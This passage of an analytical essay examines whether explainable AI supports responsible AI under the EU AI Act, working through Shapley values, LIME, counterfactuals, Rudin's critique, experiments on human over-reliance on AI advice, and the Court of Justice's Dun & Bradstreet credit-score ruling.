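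Some of the best-argued objections come from people who do not want stricter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If the duties are too heavy, delaying them until December 2027 will not make them lighter. Her criticism is strongest if the standards are late again, because the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Under the regulation, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in good time, but there is no set consequence if it does not.

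The loan applicant has the opposite objection, that she bears the consequences of delay by companies and public bodies. Until December 2027 the Act's rules on documentation, interpretable output and oversight do not protect her, although data protection law continues to apply. For some systems the wait will be much longer. The high-risk rules do not cover a system lawfully on the market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly, and the exemption extends to further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private companies have no such deadline. A software firm that releases a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could still be selling it to banks in 2031 without the documentation that Article 11 requires.

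## The proposal that explainable AI leads to responsible AI

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce outputs that people can interpret, but it leaves the technique to the provider. Many computer scientists claim more broadly that explaining models helps make AI responsible. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) made this case in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which surveys about 400 papers and was published in a journal in 2020.

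The claim is partly right. Explanation techniques help most when the people who run them want to find faults in a model, and much less when a company uses them to answer a complaint. They cannot help at all with some parts of accountability.

### The 2019 survey

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had described XAI as techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues thought this left out other purposes, such as fairness, and ignored who needs the explanation. They defined an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The same scorecard could therefore be explainable to a loan officer but not to an applicant. Even logistic regression, a standard statistical model that most researchers consider readable, may need charts before a lay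 person can follow it.

The survey sorts the literature by goal and audience. It lists nine goals, the most common of which was to give people information to support a decision. Fairness mattered mainly to regulators and the people affected by decisions. Only one paper pursued privacy. Accountability is not among the nine goals, even though the survey's subtitle ends "toward Responsible AI".

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues then divide models into those that people can understand directly and those that need a post-hoc explanation. They call the understandable ones "transparent", a narrower use of the word than in policy documents, and distinguish three levels:

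- An algorithmically transparent model is one whose path from any input to its output a person can analyse mathematically.
- In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation also makes sense by itself.
- A simulatable model is simple enough for a person to work through as a whole.

A scorecard with eight lines is simulatable, while one with 3,000 lines is at best decomposable. For opaque models, the survey lists six kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisations, local explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour, representative examples, simplified copies of the model, and relevance scores for each input.

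The survey takes its main list of responsible-AI principles from Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company where two of the twelve authors worked. The principles are fairness, transparency and explainability, benefit to people, and privacy and security by design, and they also apply to the company's suppliers. The survey adds accountability from the HLEG's guidelines.

The survey makes a different claim about explanation for each principle. For fairness, XAI techniques can reveal that a harmless-looking input, such as a postcode, is a proxy for a protected trait. For transparency, they can explain a decision to people in a way that suits their knowledge. For privacy, they can show what a model has learned about individuals, but the same techniques can also leak that information. The survey covers accountability most briefly. Of the four items the HLEG had listed under accountability,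 it connects XAI to auditability and the reporting of negative impacts, but not to trade-offs or redress.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that "XAI does not suffice on its own" and that an organisation also needs principles, training, a questionnaire about impacts and a governance model that assigns responsibilities. For governance, they preferred to rely on employees' own sense of responsibility and to use committees only for specific, important issues. This provides little accountability by Bovens's definition, because an employee who answers only to herself has no forum.

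### Stronger and weaker versions of the claim

Baker and Xiang (2023) went further in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* and argued that responsible AI could not exist without explainable AI. They used 18 academic, government and company sources to identify six pillars of responsible AI: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. They cited studies in which explainable AI had helped with each pillar, and concluded that it was the foundation of all six.

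The studies show that explanation is useful, but not that it is necessary. A bank can check whether its model refuses women more often than men with similar finances, without explaining any individual refusal. The argument about accountability also depends on Baker and Xiang's definition of it as ensuring that "a model can justify its decisions", which is similar to Dignum's 2017 definition. If accountability is a property of the model, a technique that produces justifications will seem to provide it. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) instead places the obligation on the people who design and operate the system, and treats transparency as a way to help them meet it.

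Javier Del Ser and Francisco Herrera, who co-wrote the 2019 survey, have since given explanation a smaller role. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) put XAI under auditability, which they call "required, yet not sufficient" for responsible use. In their scheme, accountability continues after an audit through monitoring and governance of the system in use. They also acknowledge the criticism of XAI and call for a separate list of explainability checks for each high-risk use. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) adopts the same definition of responsible AI, which includes auditability and accountability but not explanation.

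The stronger version of the proposal is still common. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) says there is "hardly any way around explainable AI" for a company that wants to ensure accountability, trust and transparency. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collected definitions of XAI, including one that says it brings transparency and accountability into AI systems, which makes the claim true by definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a better reason: after a system causes harm, somebody has to trace its reasoning to find out whether the design, the training data or a user was at fault. An explanation makes this possible only if it traces the reasoning accurately, which depends on how XAI techniques produce it.

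### Three techniques and one refused loan

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a small model to score loan applicants from 0 to 100 based only on their income and arrears (overdue bills). The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. The average applicant scores 50. One applicant has a low income and €600 in arrears, and she scores 20.

Applicants with her income score 40 on average, so someone who knows only her income should estimate her score at 40. Someone who knows only her arrears should estimate 45. Income alone therefore lowers the estimate by 10 points and arrears alone by 5, but together they lower it by 30. The other 15 points come from the combination, and an attribution has to divide them between income and arrears somehow.

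**Shapley values** divide them evenly. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models in a method called SHAP. Each input's share is the change it makes to the expected score, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the inputs:

φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

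Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that does not include i, s is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half:

- Income: ½ × (40 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 45) = −17.5
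- Arrears: ½ × (45 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 40) = −12.5

The shares add up to −30, the difference between her score and the average. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must account for the whole score, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

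The shares are hard to compute exactly because a model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets to consider. Software therefore estimates them, often by assuming that the inputs are independent, though income and arrears rarely are.

**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

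1. Create many variations of the case, for example by removing some of the applicant's details.
2. Run the original model, f, on each variation z.
3. Give each variation a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the real case x. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Find the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where Ω is a penalty for complexity.

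The simple model is usually linear with only a few inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation. The loan example has four variations, with scores of 50, 40, 45 and 20. If all four have equal weight, the coefficients are −17.5 for income and −12.5 for arrears. These equal the Shapley values, although the simple model gives the applicant a score of 23.75 instead of 20. If σ is very small, the coefficients approach −25 and −20. With more inputs, LIME has to draw its variations at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

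LIME can still be very good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

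**Counterfactual explanations** come from a search for the altered applicant x′ who is closest to the real one and would get the loan:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 40

The function d measures how large the change is or how much it costs. Suppose paying off the €600 in arrears would raise the applicant's score to 42. This is slightly above the average for her income, because some people with that income have arrears. If she left the arrears unpaid, she would need another €700 a month to reach 40. If d is the money she has to find within a year, paying off the arrears is much cheaper.

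But the bank chose d. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a change should be measured by how hard it is for the applicant. An applicant with a job offer may find it easier to raise her income than to pay a lump sum. The bank does not know this, and she may find out only when she tries.

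The choice of comparison group can also change the answer. If the bank calculates Shapley values using only applicants with the same income, the starting point is 40 instead of 50. Income then gets no share, because everyone in the group has the same income.

| Method | Income | Arrears | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with all applicants | −17.5 | −12.5 | Income |
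| Shapley values, compared with applicants on her income | 0 | −20 | Arrears |
| LIME, very small σ | −25 | −20 | Income |
| Cheapest counterfactual | No change | Pay off €600 | Arrears |

Each of these is calculated correctly, so the bank could truthfully give either income or arrears as the main reason. The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant deciding what to do next. Someone who suspects that the bank marks down people on low incomes would find the comparison with all applicants more useful, but a bank that sent only counterfactuals might never have to mention income.

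### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that developers should not use opaque models with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions when they could build interpretable ones. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

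An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but misdescribe how the model works. US courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the system of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race could help to predict the scores through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, "because you are black" would be a false explanation of a score, although COMPAS could still disadvantage a racial group without using race as an input.

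Her alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is a machine-learned list of three rules. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check those rules in a minute. COMPAS's questionnaire is also so long that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

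Many developers accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls the idea that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability a myth, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from using interpretable models, because these revealed mistakes in the data.

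Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree with much of this. They accept that complex models are not always more accurate, and advise developers to consider interpretable ones first. But they think there is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the underlying relationship is complex and the data are varied and plentiful. Rudin's evidence is strong for loans and bail, where the data fit in a table. It is weaker for images, although she describes some early interpretable models for them, and nobody has built a chatbot simple enough for a person to understand in full.

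Her point about the 90% also has a partial answer. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME is faithful near the case it explains, and they suggest estimating this faithfulness and reporting it to the user. An explanation is easier to use safely when its error is stated, though a refused applicant may not know what to do with the figure.

Rudin considers the commercial obstacle the hardest, since a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it. If so, the problem is secrecy, which disclosure would solve without any XAI technique.

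Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs as well. A milder proposal would have companies report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. The AI Act adopted neither. It seems better to start with the milder rule, because it costs little and would give a supervisor a specific question to ask the bank.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

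Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from the interests of the people involved. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank explaining a refusal to somebody who may challenge it would prefer an explanation that the person cannot contest.

Their experiments show how much choice the bank has:

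- They applied four methods to the same model's prediction for the same person, using an income dataset with 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large share, while a method based on counterfactuals put the ninth input on top.
- Two models trained on a diabetes dataset agreed on 94% of their predictions. The SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient about whom both models agreed.
- In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. For a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another.
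- On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

Several of these results are single examples from small datasets, so they show that a company can have this much discretion but not how often it would matter. The bank can use this discretion without lying, by trying several reputable methods and sending the applicant whichever result is hardest to dispute.

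A company can also manipulate explanations deliberately. LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on artificial applicants, some of whom resemble no real person, such as someone with an income of €900 a month and a €2 million mortgage. If the company changes how its model treats these unrealistic applicants, it can change the explanations without changing any real decision. Bordt and colleagues cite studies in which researchers manipulated explanations this way. The 2019 survey had already cited research in which post-hoc techniques produced fair-looking explanations for unfair models.

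A supervisor can check whether the explanations reflect the model's behaviour only if she can run the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that she then no longer needs the explanations. She can submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their address and see whether the scores change.

One reply is that the methods disagree because they are used to answer different questions. Shapley values show how an applicant differs from a comparison group, and a counterfactual shows what would get her the loan. A regulator could therefore prescribe the method, the comparison group and the measure of cost. That would remove much, but not all, of the bank's discretion, because the explanation also depends on the model, which the bank chooses. (In a case on credit scoring, the EU's top court has addressed what EU law currently requires of such an explanation.)

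The claim that explanations are redundant is also more convincing for a supervisor than for the applicant, who has a letter and no access to the model. She can at least test a counterfactual. If she pays off the €600 and the same model still scores her below 40, she knows that the bank misinformed her. But she cannot learn from a true statement about her arrears whether the bank treats people with low incomes fairly.

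I would not expect interpretable models to end the problem either.

Rudin observes that a dataset often supports many models of nearly equal accuracy, and she welcomes this because experts can choose the one that is easiest to understand. A bank could use the same freedom to choose the model that would look best in court. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposing interests.

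The most useful reply is in Bordt and colleagues' own argument. They accept that a supervisor's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and insist only that she design and run them herself. A Shapley calculation in the bank's letter is weak evidence, but the same calculation is much better evidence if the supervisor has chosen the comparison group.

### What explanation supplies to each principle

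Baker and Xiang's evidence is strongest for fairness. In one study they describe, researchers trained models to predict which young offenders would reoffend. LIME showed that the models relied heavily on fixed traits such as sex and nationality when these were available. Separate fairness measures showed that the models were then more likely to wrongly label men and foreigners as future offenders. LIME helped the researchers identify which traits to examine, but no technique can determine which differences in treatment are unfair.

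Counterfactuals measure a model's robustness by showing how much an input has to change before the decision flips. If the change has to be large, small errors or attacks are less likely to flip the decision. For safety, explanations let experts compare the factors a model relied on with their own knowledge. For example, doctors deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator can check whether those factors make medical sense. Experiments on users are needed to find out whether people catch more mistakes this way.

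The claim that explainability is a "foundation" of responsible AI is weakest for privacy. Baker and Xiang cite studies in which explanations still worked after developers added noise to the data or trained models without pooling hospitals' records. These studies show that explanation is compatible with privacy, but not that it makes data more private. Baker and Xiang also report that some attacks on private data were slightly more successful against models that came with explanations.

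Explanations support transparency by describing how inputs led to an output, and much of the evidence that they do so consists of users' ratings. In one study, radiologists found counterfactual explanations of X-ray classifications easier to understand than the alternatives. A high rating shows that the radiologists found an explanation clear, but the explanation could still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

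Explanations help with accountability by giving people information to base their questions on. Baker and Xiang describe a self-driving car that changes lanes to avoid one car and hits another. XAI techniques could help establish why it changed lanes, and Baker and Xiang suggest that courts could then hold the AI system accountable for its actions. But a court needs a person or company that can pay damages, and knowing why the car changed lanes does not settle whether that should be the manufacturer, the software supplier or the owner.

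Some researchers treat explanation and recourse as separate requirements. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recounts three conditions that the computer scientist Michael Winikoff set for trusting autonomous systems: a social framework for recourse, an ability to explain harmful decisions, and checks that the system behaves as it should. Being able to explain a harmful decision does not create a framework for recourse.

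An explanation also does not give anyone at the bank the duty to correct a wrong record, or give a supervisor the power to impose a fine. Managers have to assign that duty, and legislators have to create the forum and its powers.

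## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

A loan officer who is given an explanation still has to notice when the model is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, assumes that people can do this if they understand the system well enough. Researchers have tested that assumption in dozens of experiments, and on average explanations help very little. People who see an explanation tend to agree with the model more often, including when it is wrong. The clearest exceptions are tasks where people can check the answer or the argument themselves.

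### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using eight facts about each, such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Most participants also had help from a model.

The model came in four versions, which used either two of the eight facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and were either clear or opaque. The clear versions showed people how much the model added for each input, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while the opaque ones showed only the predicted price. All four made the same predictions for every apartment but one, so differences in people's behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model. The clear versions were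 the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends, and their explanations were perfectly faithful because they showed the model itself.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices, then moved on to twelve more. For each of these, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were included to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three. The model did not account for how unusual these combinations were, so the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price.

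People with the clear two-input model were the best at guessing what their model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model followed theirs. Having any model made people more accurate on those apartments, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

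People with clear models stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people with opaque models did. They also made larger errors than people with opaque models on the two-bathroom apartment, where people with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard that there was a model, and could revise their estimates later. This time, people with clear models corrected the large errors about as well as everyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the earlier failures may have occurred because the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout, or because people anchored on the model's prediction when they had just worked it out.

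In the fourth experiment, 800 participants skipped the guessing step, and half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again corrected its mistakes less. Since they had not guessed the prediction first, distraction seems a likelier cause than guessing. People who saw the warning departed further from the bad predictions, and the difference between the clear and opaque models was no longer significant among them.

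The participants were lay people doing one task with very few unusual apartments, and a professional valuer might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. The researchers also knew which apartments were unusual, which made it easier for the warning to work. Software can flag unusual cases, but in the loan example the stranger's missed payment would look like any other.

Seeing how a model works can also make people overrule it too readily. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an interpretable model with an opaque one in a field experiment at a multinational fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown, summarising the research for MIT Sloan, wrote that people who can see how an algorithm works may be more inclined to second-guess it.

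### Why better scores can mislead

Earlier researchers often concluded that explanations help, because people who saw them made more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if they have understood nothing.

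Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the LSAT questions.

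On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, people who saw explanations did slightly better even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

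Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

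When people were better at the task than the AI, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

More recent analyses have mostly confirmed this. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could have been zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

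In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This is the pooled finding most favourable to explanations, but Bansal and colleagues' objection applies to it, since an explanation could produce such a gain just by making people defer to a stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

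Other researchers think the experiments have not tested explanations fairly. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although that estimate comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero.

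None of those studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer. Their participants, working with the AI, did better than either the AI or people working alone, but they did so even when the AI showed only a confidence score. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it does not seem to be enough.

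### Explanations written by language models

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a language model's written commentary to XAI charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, but neither rating measures whether they caught a mistake.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong unaided. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

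| What came with Theta's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Three of the twelve wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants sometimes noticed such contradictions, but still agreed with the self-contradictory answers in about 70% of cases.

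In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Participants followed the model's predictions more often when these came with a neutrally worded explanation, but their own predictions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with the model's wrong predictions.

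Explanations can also mislead experienced evaluators. Lane and Boussioux (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 experienced evaluators make 3,002 decisions about 48 innovations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that AI recommendations alone improved the decisions, while recommendations with written explanations did not, even though evaluators followed those more often. The explanations made evaluators especially likely to accept wrong advice to reject an innovation. Advice counts as wrong here if an expert panel disagreed with it, though panels can also misjudge new ideas.

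The best result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people ten LSAT questions with AI answers, four of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors. Those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5% and agreed with more of the AI's correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. Explanations written by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues, helped much less.

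On visual puzzles, by contrast, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant. In a separate study, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing its explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

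I would treat the LSAT figure cautiously because each group had only 20 people, but it makes sense. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and someone who doesn't know Brazil's population cannot check a claim about it without a source. Even on the LSAT, people with the best explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

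### Designs that might work better

The third apartment experiment suggests an easy remedy, which is to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that slows people down and makes them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. It also cites research in which asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective versions frustrating, which matters if they have 60 files to get through in a day.

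Forcing functions can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which these functions worsened automation bias, and mentions doctors who stop responding to frequent alerts. Committing first also has a weakness when a person makes the same mistake as the model. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed with a model's verdict noticed fewer errors in its reasoning.

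The computer scientist Tim Miller makes a more ambitious proposal, that systems should stop recommending answers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this approach, called evaluative AI, with the usual one, "recommend and defend". An evaluative system would show a loan officer the evidence for and against approving a loan and let her decide.

The evidence on evaluative AI is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which it improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with a recommendation and explanation, although people also ignored good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. In that experiment people had to ask for the evidence, and few took much interest in it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software should hide a model's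 workings until somebody asks to see them. This avoids the distraction, but the low interest in that experiment suggests that many people may never ask.

In a similar earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI also explained its second choice when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they could doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

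Explanations may be more useful for deciding whether a person or the AI should handle a case. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively.

The strongest reply is that end users are the wrong people to test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design cases the model would get wrong because they saw from the model itself that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They thought this would have been harder with an opaque model. The same information that distracted participants thus helped the model's developers predict where it would fail. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues discovered that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". Developers and auditors can spend a week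 running one model on invented cases and correcting what they find, whereas a loan officer has a few minutes and can correct only the case in front of her.

### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

These experiments weaken the case for any law that treats an understandable output as evidence of effective oversight. The participants who best understood the apartment model were among the worst at correcting its large errors. A provider could meet the AI Act's requirement for interpretable output without helping the loan officers catch more mistakes.

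A supervisor could ask for direct evidence instead. The bank would plant errors in a set of files, give the files to its officers, and show only some officers the explanations. It would report how often each group followed correct scores and overruled wrong ones. Both figures are necessary because an officer who rejected every score would catch every error.

Even this test would probably overstate how well the officers catch mistakes in their daily work. Theta was wrong half the time and Cohen and colleagues' AI 40% of the time, far more often than a model that a bank would buy. People who see one error in several hundred files are likely to check less carefully. The officers also get little of the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay but seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

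Reviewers need the underlying evidence as well as the explanation. The loan officer needs the credit bureau's original record to discover that the missed payment was a stranger's, just as Theta's users needed sources. She also needs a reason to look for the mistake. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which people played loan officers for a private US lender. They wanted the AI's predictions but, when their own earnings were at stake, avoided explanations that might reveal unfairness.

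When the model is more accurate than the reviewer, the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that having a person approve every decision will tend to make the decisions worse. Legislators may still want a person involved, because accuracy is only one of their aims, but routine approval makes poor use of that person. Review after a complaint seems more promising, because the applicant can explain that the missed payment was never hers, which neither the model nor the officer knew. Most of these experiments tested something closer to routine approval, with no affected person to supply new facts.

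## The EU court ruling on explaining a credit score

In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that data protection law entitles people to an explanation of an automated credit score, and set out what the explanation must cover. Companies keep a good deal of freedom over its form, but they can no longer decide for themselves which parts of it are trade secrets.

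### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy enough, and the operator relied on that automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had calculated her score. It also had not adequately explained why it could not tell her more.

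The 2019 decision was final, but D&B provided nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to act. The city refused, saying D&B had already done enough, so she took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

To enforce the decision, the Vienna court had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items:

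- the personal data that D&B had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

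The Vienna judges had good reason to want a check, because the score D&B had disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, yet she had actually been assessed as unable to afford €10 a month. In February 2022 they referred six questions to the Court of Justice. They asked how much detail makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify the information and use it to contest the decision, and what should happen when it includes trade secrets or other people's data.

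### The disputed right to an explanation

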